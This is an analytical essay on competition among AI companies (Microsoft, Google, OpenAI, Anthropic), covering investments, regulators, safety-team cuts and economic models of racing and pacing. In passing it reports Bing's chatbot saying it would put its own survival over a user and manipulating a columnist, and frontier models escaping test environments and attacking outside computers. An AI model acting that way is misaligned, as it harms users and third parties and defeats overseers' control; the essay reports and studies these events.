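
Yet the models Microsoft released that summer were mostly small and cheap. *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) describes a cybersecurity model that Microsoft said had beaten Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on one benchmark at half the cost. But the model got this score as part of a system that passed the hardest tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models, so the result is partly due to OpenAI.

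### A better model with a quarter of the computing?

Microsoft made its boldest claim in October 2026, after finishing the initial training of MAI-Base-2, a much larger model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to train and run. Suleyman reportedly told employees on 15 October that it was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* takes his remarks from a Business Insider report.

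A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. Suleyman was comparing how well the two models predicted patterns in information. A better predictor usually makes a better starting point, but much of a model's skill at mathematics and programming now comes from the further training, which Microsoft had not finished. OpenAI had also begun to release a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the month before.

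Using a quarter of the computing is impressive but plausible. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold saving would take about 16 months. Microsoft trained its model in August and September 2026. If OpenAI trained its base model six or eight months earlier, ordinary progress would explain about half of the saving.

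Nobody outside Microsoft could check the result. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, found no public benchmarks and no release date. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) noted that the public announcement compared the model only with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and did not mention OpenAI's. Microsoft said that its model was 4 to 12 times more efficient to train than DeepSeek's best base model, but Suleyman reportedly told staff only the higher number.

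Microsoft's training run used about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days, or 14.6 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, which is only a guess, the run cost about $58 million. Epoch's older estimates of training costs imply about $2.6 billion for the most expensive run of 2026. Even if the $4 guess is far too low, Microsoft was not yet spending close to that on one model.

In November Microsoft released another group of specialised models and again competed mainly on price. It said that its programming model, MAI Code 2, had 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautioned that Microsoft had chosen the benchmarks and that promotional discounts might explain some of the price difference. Microsoft was still working on a general-purpose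 frontier model.

By late 2026, Microsoft had become a serious competitor in cheap models, but there was no independent evidence that it had reached the frontier. Competition from Microsoft could slightly slow progress at the frontier. A bank that moves its routine programming from OpenAI to Microsoft pays less, and OpenAI loses revenue that might have paid for its next model. But OpenAI might respond by improving its best models faster, because Microsoft can't yet match them.

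Microsoft also had a reason, largely unrelated to Google, to build its own models. Whenever it answers a question with one of them, it avoids paying a supplier, and Ehsan quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, as calling the use of different models "a margin improvement opportunity". Satya Nadella's worry in 2022 that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft suggests a further motive, to avoid depending on a partner that competes with it.

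### Google and Microsoft both own part of Anthropic

Google trains its own model, Gemini, while also funding a competitor, Anthropic. It first invested in Anthropic in late 2022, around the time FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's largest backer, went bankrupt. In October 2023 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, and it added another $1 billion in early 2025. According to court documents that The New York Times obtained that March, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats.

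Google also sells computing power to Anthropic. In October 2025 the companies announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million of Google's own AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google could have used those chips to train or run Gemini. Its cloud business evidently thought a large customer was worth having even if it competed with another part of the company.

Microsoft followed on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3. Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to invest $15 billion in Anthropic, up to $5 billion of it from Microsoft. Anthropic agreed to spend $30 billion on Azure, six times Microsoft's maximum investment. Mint reported that the deal valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, up from $183 billion in September. At that price, $5 billion would buy little more than 1% of the company, so Microsoft probably cared more about the cloud contract than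 about influence.

By then Microsoft owned part of OpenAI and was about to own part of Anthropic, Google owned part of Anthropic, and all four companies sold AI to businesses, so this does not look much like a contest between two sides.

### Does part-ownership soften competition?

A company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival succeeds, so it has less reason to compete hard. In the earlier example, keeping the outsider out was worth $60 million a year to the incumbent, and the outsider would have earned $30 million a year by entering.

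Now suppose the incumbent owns 27% of the outsider, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. If the outsider gets in, the incumbent receives about $8 million of its profit, so the value of keeping it out falls to $52 million. With a 14% share, like Google's in Anthropic, the value would be $56 million. In both cases, the incumbent still has most of its incentive to keep the outsider out.

Ownership matters more if the new technology makes the old one worthless. In that case, the winner earns $130 million a year and the loser earns nothing. An incumbent that owned 27% of the outsider would get $35 million a year even if it lost the race, so winning would earn it $95 million a year more than losing, instead of $130 million. These stakes should therefore weaken competition more if AGI replaces most existing businesses than if it is an ordinary product.

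Microsoft's revenue share softens competition further, because Microsoft receives $20 whenever a customer pays OpenAI $100 and may also profit from supplying the computing. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, further sales by OpenAI bring Microsoft no extra revenue share, so Microsoft has more to gain by taking OpenAI's customers. The two companies may therefore compete harder in the later years of the April 2026 agreement.

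An investment may change the investor's incentive to compete, but it also gives the laboratory cash and chips, and an investor without votes can't easily tell the laboratory to slow down. Google's early investment probably sped up Anthropic more per dollar than its later ones did, because Anthropic was then a small company that had just lost its main backer. By November 2025 plenty of investors wanted to invest in Anthropic, and Microsoft's contribution may have mattered mainly because it came with access to scarce computing power.

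The investments seem to have funded more competition than they prevented. Google and Microsoft still built their own models after investing in Anthropic and OpenAI, and both laboratories became stronger rivals. But more competitors can make frontier development harder to fund. Mint noted that the laboratories were keeping prices low by burning cash, and that more competition would make it harder for them to earn enough to justify their spending.

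### What the regulators decided

Competition authorities in Britain and the United States investigated control and market power in these partnerships, but did not ask whether the deals sped up AI progress.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. For a few days Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, had seemed about to replace it, which raised the question of how independent OpenAI was. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at the two companies in December.

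In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It thought that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that the decision should not be read as giving the partnership a clean bill of health. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

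The CMA had made a similar decision about Google and Anthropic in November 2024, when it found that Google did not have enough influence for the deal to count as a merger. It found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff did count as a merger, but did not expect it to reduce competition much because Inflection had so few users. User numbers are a reasonable measure of competition for customers, but a weaker measure of competition at the frontier, where a laboratory with few users can still push others to move faster.

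In late 2024, as part of its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying that banning Google from holding such investments could have unintended consequences, and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments. The department apparently thought that a forced sale might weaken one of Google's competitors.

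In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They had used legal orders to get information from all five companies. They found that the cloud companies had received shares of the laboratories' revenue or equity, some rights to be consulted or to control decisions, and commitments that the laboratories would spend much of the invested money on their cloud services. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

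The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the laboratories to switch clouds. OpenAI's later deals with other suppliers suggest that a large laboratory can negotiate the freedom to use other clouds, although OpenAI did not win the right to sell all its products through any cloud until 2026.

They also warned that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that other competitors could not. Suleyman's speech in October 2026 suggests how useful such information might be. According to Mint, Microsoft based its comparison with GPT-5.6 on technical information it had about OpenAI's models. Google would have had no such access, so it would have had to guess how much computing OpenAI had used.

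## Whether haste cut safety work

A company can release a model sooner by testing it less. This does little to speed up the next frontier model, because most testing happens after training ends. OpenAI says it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, but Microsoft put an early version into Bing five weeks before OpenAI released the model. If Microsoft tested too little, it released a product a few weeks earlier but probably didn't speed up frontier development.

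Most of the evidence from that winter comes from a New York Times report of 7 April 2023, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. It drew on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The best-known passage quotes an email sent that March by Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at such a moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run because it started first, sometimes by only weeks.

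Schillace wrote this about a month after the new Bing came out, so the email can't explain that launch. He was also talking about problems that can be fixed, which leaves room to worry about those that can't. But a company often has to test a product to learn whether a problem can be fixed, and his argument that weeks matter leaves little time for testing. Bing is a poor example of his theory, since its long head start in AI answers hardly changed its market share.

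### Google's review of Bard

After ChatGPT came out, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which cited the Times. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for releases, and asked them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who ran the company's Responsible Innovation group, later told her staff that Walker had asked the executives for their concerns and then said, "Let's get in line," according to a recording that the Times reviewed. Some of the executives replied that they would keep to their safety standards.

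In March 2023 two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it was not ready, even with its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks. She did not deny in her reply that she removed the recommendation. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, so the reviewers may have made the launch smaller even though they could not stop it.

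ChatGPT's release probably made Google's managers less patient with objections, but Google had also overruled critics when it had no rival to catch. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked there part-time, publish a paper arguing that the largest models are more vulnerable to attack and risk exposing private data. He published it through his university instead and later resigned, citing "research censorship".

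### Microsoft's ethics team

The pressure at Microsoft began before ChatGPT. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other groups, leaving about seven. It eliminated what remained of the team on 6 March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

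John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the October cut in a recorded meeting. He said Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. Fortune commented that it was easy to see the final layoffs as the removal of "bothersome friction".

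Microsoft disputed that reading. It told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its principles, both in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Natasha Crampton, who ran that office, told the Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Moving specialists into product teams can be sensible, since they see problems earlier there. But someone who reports to a product's manager may find it harder to argue for delaying that product. Five current and former employees also told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines.

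In one of its last projects, before Microsoft released an image generator in October 2022, the team warned that users could copy an artist's style by typing the artist's name. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft did neither before the launch, though the company said it had changed the tool in response. Ethicists working on the Bing chatbot also asked what data OpenAI had used for training and got no answer, according to three people involved. Crampton said key staff had access to the data.

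None of this work concerned the danger that a very capable model might escape human control. The cuts are good evidence that Microsoft put speed ahead of some kinds of care, but they are little evidence of how it would have handled a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Bing's threats and Microsoft's fix

The new Bing went wrong within days, mostly in long conversations. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour exchange with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it said that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married, according to Fortune.

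On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes the limit as a way to keep the chatbot from behaving erratically. Microsoft raised the limit to six a few days later and to 30 by June. Schillace could fairly have cited this as a problem that the company fixed after launch without lasting damage. But a few testers holding long conversations could have found it before launch, and at least some testers did.

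Users in India had complained about a Bing chatbot in late 2022. Semafor found a Microsoft forum post from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". A customer service representative did not seem to understand her complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, first said that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that the model could give inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

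Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms together and built new ways of measuring them. His account is compatible with the complaints, because a company can test carefully for hate speech and still miss problems that appear in the second hour of a conversation.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A more serious charge is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public without the required approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

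The Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises the story, says an independent member of OpenAI's own board heard about the test from an employee after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The New Yorker gave a similar account in April 2026. According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, the magazine also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, and quoted a researcher, Jacob Hilton, as saying the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

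Microsoft's statements have changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which did not address what happened in late 2022. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that the company has since confirmed that they had. An admission that contradicts an earlier denial is strong evidence, so the main claim is probably true. The claim is also compatible with what Microsoft told the British government, if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider release.

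The test in India and the October cut to the ethics team both suggest that Microsoft was in a hurry before ChatGPT made Google hurry too.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to study how a race to build the first very powerful AI could make teams less careful. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and if its AI causes a disaster, everyone suffers.

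Suppose that two teams know each other's ability, that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and that each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could choose just under 0.2 and win. The leader can therefore choose at most 0.3, the level at which a rival that takes no precautions can only tie. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If each team minded losing only half as much, the leader could choose 0.6, because its rival would rather lose to a team with a fairly safe AI than win with an unsafe one.

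The table gives the average chance of disaster in one version of the model. In this version, each team's ability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and each team still thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information also increases the danger. Two teams that know nothing about their relative strength take full precautions, because cutting them would reduce safety more than it raised either team's chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions. But when rivalry is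 milder, learning about competitors can also reduce the danger, because a team that sees it has a long lead can be careful.

The model gives some reason to worry, both because AI companies can quickly measure each other's progress and because there are more of them at the frontier than in 2022. But it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was partly safety research, and it also helped make ChatGPT a product that people wanted.

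### People racing for a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, partly funded the work.

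In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round. Each player got 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The winner also got a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

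Choosing Unsafe created a risk only for a winner. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

Even the 90% version gave players a good reason to take some risk. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would face a 10% chance of losing everything but would otherwise win the whole prize, earning about 99 units on average.

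Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate gambling task would also play more safely. Neither prediction held. The finding in their title came from a later search for other patterns.

After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player one step further behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first choice of the game. A simpler analysis gave an estimate in the opposite direction, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

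The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the same analysis, seeing the rival choose Unsafe was associated with 83% higher odds of choosing it too, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this association may not reflect a direct effect of one move on the next.

### The same race with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that gave the game to language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. Among the models, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most often, at 83%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

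A model's choices depended heavily on the wording of the task. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious, the models they tested this way chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Races with three to five players gave little support to the idea that more competitors mean more danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, but the payoffs also changed.

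It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail on a different, much smaller model, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Neither experiment can show what the board of Google or Microsoft would do. A person playing for £2 against a stranger has no customers, lawyers or reputation to protect, and nobody outside the game gets hurt. A company's decision also passes through many people, including some whose job is to object. The human experiment does provide evidence that people who are not inclined to take risks may take some when their rival does, which makes Montgomery's account of pressure from above easier to believe.

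### Whether careful companies gain customers

Several things work against a race in which every company copies the most reckless competitor and safety keeps falling. Mistakes can be expensive, as the fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's error suggested, and businesses that use AI in their own work want it to be reliable. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, used this argument in Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*, saying that regulation would build trust among companies and consumers. A company can also learn from failure. Fortune credited Microsoft's lead in early 2023 partly to lessons from Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016, though the new Bing's behavior in its first two weeks makes that hard to accept.

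One argument for early release, presented by The Decoder, is that large models can do society much good only if companies develop them together with society. By this reasoning, a flawed chatbot with a small audience is useful because people discover its problems before anyone depends on it.

But customers did not punish Microsoft much. In March 2023, a month after Sydney, the company said that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, about a third of them new. That October, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that the gamble seemed to be working out well. In February 2024, Microsoft was again investigating disturbing and harmful messages from its chatbot, by then called Copilot (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*).

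Customers mostly notice failures such as an insult or a wrong answer. They can't easily tell whether a company has checked that its model won't help someone make a weapon, so they can't reward it for checking. Competition on safety will therefore probably produce polite, accurate products more reliably than thorough tests for rare disasters. Pichai wrote in the Financial Times in May 2023 that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", PYMNTS reported. That is easy to write, and Google had released Bard against its own reviewers' advice two months earlier.

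### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Both companies now do more formal safety work than they did in 2023. Google published a framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities in May 2024, and Microsoft published one in February 2025. Following these frameworks under pressure would be better evidence of a commitment to safety than having them.

Google's record is mixed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led many benchmarks, in March 2025, but took about three weeks to publish even a short account of the safety tests. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about such testing, which it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had called the first release experimental, the word Gennai used about Bard.

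Google was more careful in November 2025. It published a report on dangerous capabilities with Gemini 3 and gave outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, early access. It also held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, to allow more time for safety tests, and released it 16 days after the main model. OpenAI declared its own "code red" during those weeks, so Google evidently thought a short delay was acceptable while it was ahead. This fits the idea that a company with some lead over its rivals can be more careful, though a single 16-day delay is weak evidence.

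Microsoft accepted a longer delay with Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that AI can search what a user has done. It planned to launch Recall in June 2024, but security researchers showed how easily other software could read the records, and Microsoft did not release it widely until April 2025. Recall was unrelated to frontier AI development, but it visibly threatened ordinary customers' privacy, and a company can expect to be punished for that kind of problem.

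In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI. Hindustan Times' *Never resist correction, shutdown* (2026) reported that under the draft, Microsoft's systems must never resist being corrected or switched off. The code can be judged only when following it would delay a product.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that testing has itself become dangerous. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a copy of a New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests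 and attacked outside computers. There is no similar account of managers at Google ignoring a warning, so Google's failure may have come more from underestimating the model than from haste.

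## Whether rival firms can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. Hassabis's answer is compatible with Google's behavior since 2022, because a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still tell his researchers to hurry.

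### A pledge that depends on the other side

Slowing down together is a collective action problem: every firm would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues applied this idea to AI companies in 2019, defining cooperation as continuing to spend an acceptable amount on safety. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same, would gain a lot if both cooperated, would lose little by cooperating alone, would gain little by not cooperating when its rival does, and would suffer badly if neither cooperated.

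Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and its careless rival earns 8. A company should then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If inspections cut the careless rival's earnings from 8 to 6, that threshold falls to one-half. If those earnings were 12 instead, a company would earn more by being careless even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

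Askell and colleagues proposed four ways to improve these odds. Companies and others could correct false beliefs about AI, such as the belief that its risks can safely be ignored or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Companies could work together on shared research and engineering problems. They could also open more of their development to outside oversight. Companies that follow safety and ethical standards could receive some reward.

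American nuclear operators and the chemical industry have both tried to regulate themselves. The nuclear operators have an organisation that inspects their plants, and experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that the nuclear organisation has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

All of this leaves companies free to compete on research as hard as they like. Pacing means deliberately keeping capability research slower than it could be, so companies would also have to give up some of that competition.

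### When pacing pays both firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each firm can stop, race (develop as fast as it can) or choose any speed in between. Safety research advances at a fixed speed that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

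Each firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A year of racing raises a firm's capability by 1, so its profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival races. Safety advances by g a year.

If α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, profits grow at a rate of α − β = 0.2 a year when both firms race, and half as fast, at 0.1, when both keep to the speed of safety research. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 to each firm's yearly growth rate. If the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are above the safe level, both do better by pacing when the yearly disaster rate is more than 0.1. A rate of 0.1 means a little under a 10% chance of disaster in a year.

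Firms can keep racing even when the disaster rate is above 0.10. At a rate of 0.15, both would prefer to pace together, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground without reducing the danger, which now depends on its rival's model. A firm with a small lead can do a little better, since it can hold the frontier at the safe level until its rival catches up. But while it waits, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α = 0.25 a year, with no slowdown by its rival to offset the loss, so waiting alone is worthwhile only if the disaster rate is above 0.25. Between 0.10 and 0.25, a firm should race or pace according to what it expects its rival to do.

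In this model, both firms pace without a contract because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. If one firm starts slightly behind, it races until it catches up while the leader waits, and then they pace together.

Rival firms can also start slowing down too late. If they are already above the safe level, they have to stop and wait for safety research while their existing models remain dangerous. If the disaster rate is 0.15 and the firms discount future profit at 30% a year, waiting is better than racing only when the wait is shorter than about a year.

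Real firms also differ in how much they gain from racing. Most of Google's profit comes from search, so a better model probably raises its total profit by a smaller percentage than it would a start-up's. Suppose racing adds 0.1 a year to the growth of Google's profit and 0.3 to the start-up's. Google would then prefer pacing at any disaster rate above 0.05, while the start-up would prefer it only above 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing requires every firm to prefer it, so the firm that gains most from racing can prevent it.

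### What secrecy does to pacing

The threat to speed up works only if a firm can see that its rival has cheated. In another version of the model, each firm deploys its AI systems after a fixed delay, and its rival learns nothing about them until then. A firm that cheats can race in secret during the delay and still be ahead when its rival responds.

The table uses the same numbers as before. It gives the value of each course in years' worth of current profit.

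| Yearly disaster rate | Both race | Both pace | What can last if progress is visible | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing | Any |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. At a disaster rate of 0.12, a delay of about that length would almost be enough to make pacing fail. At higher rates the delay would matter much less, because cheating would be too dangerous for the firm doing it.

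In the model, a firm's hidden AI systems are harmless until it deploys them. That assumption looks doubtful now that OpenAI's systems have escaped from tests. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a firm that cheats puts itself at risk sooner, which should discourage some cheating. But it also exposes its rival to a danger the rival can't see.

### When a firm doubts its rival

*Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing further, so a firm that stops keeps its profits and adds no more risk. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the danger of going further outweighs what a firm could gain by pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. Each is willing to stop there because its rival will see it and want to stop as well.

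If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster. But in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, this can happen only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice (taking the model's unit of time as a year). The disaster rate in the example is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, so firms have a strong reason to stop.

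Doubts about whether the rival is sensible do more damage. Suppose each firm fears that the other will never stop, whatever the danger, and gives it only an 8% chance of being reasonable. The effect of better monitoring is then surprising:

- If it takes more than about 28 months on average to notice that a rival has stopped, two reasonable firms can both stop at the start, although they may also race forever.
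- If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster.
- If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first, and it becomes less likely that two reasonable firms race forever.

Moderately fast monitoring is harmful here because it gives a firm less to lose by racing until it sees its rival stop. If both firms wait like this, neither stops. The exact figures mean little, because 8% trust is enough only when racing is almost certain to be disastrous for the firm doing it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every small step towards openness makes a pause easier.

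The result also depends on the danger ending when firms stop. If existing models keep endangering everyone, a higher risk can make the race longer, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much difference a joint slowdown would make. Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

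In the main case, three racing laboratories each use half of their computing for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same share, their joint profit would be highest at 0.06%. At that share, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% share, and sets the advantage of arriving early so that racing laboratories would want that share. The model therefore estimates how much difference a common rule would make if a race took 18 months, but it doesn't show that a real race would take that long.

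The two outcomes differ because laboratories weigh different losses when they race than when they act together. For the three together, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.25%, which offsets the cost of receiving their money a month later. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of 8.3%. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, the added risk that one laboratory's speed imposes on the others. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

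The common rule makes less difference when the danger is lower. The table compares Gan's two cases. The 48-month figure is calculated from his formula for arrival dates.

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Time when racing | 18 months | 18 months |
| Time under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Computing spent on capability research under the rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
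| Chance of catastrophe under the rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Risk reduction a racing laboratory wants for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the difference in catastrophe risk due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

The last row is an average because the answer depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. At 25%, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. A policy that only reduced the profit from being first would therefore achieve less if AI is less dangerous than the main case assumes.

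Few governments would impose a delay of four years, but Gan also works out a milder rule. Under the best rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months, development would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%.

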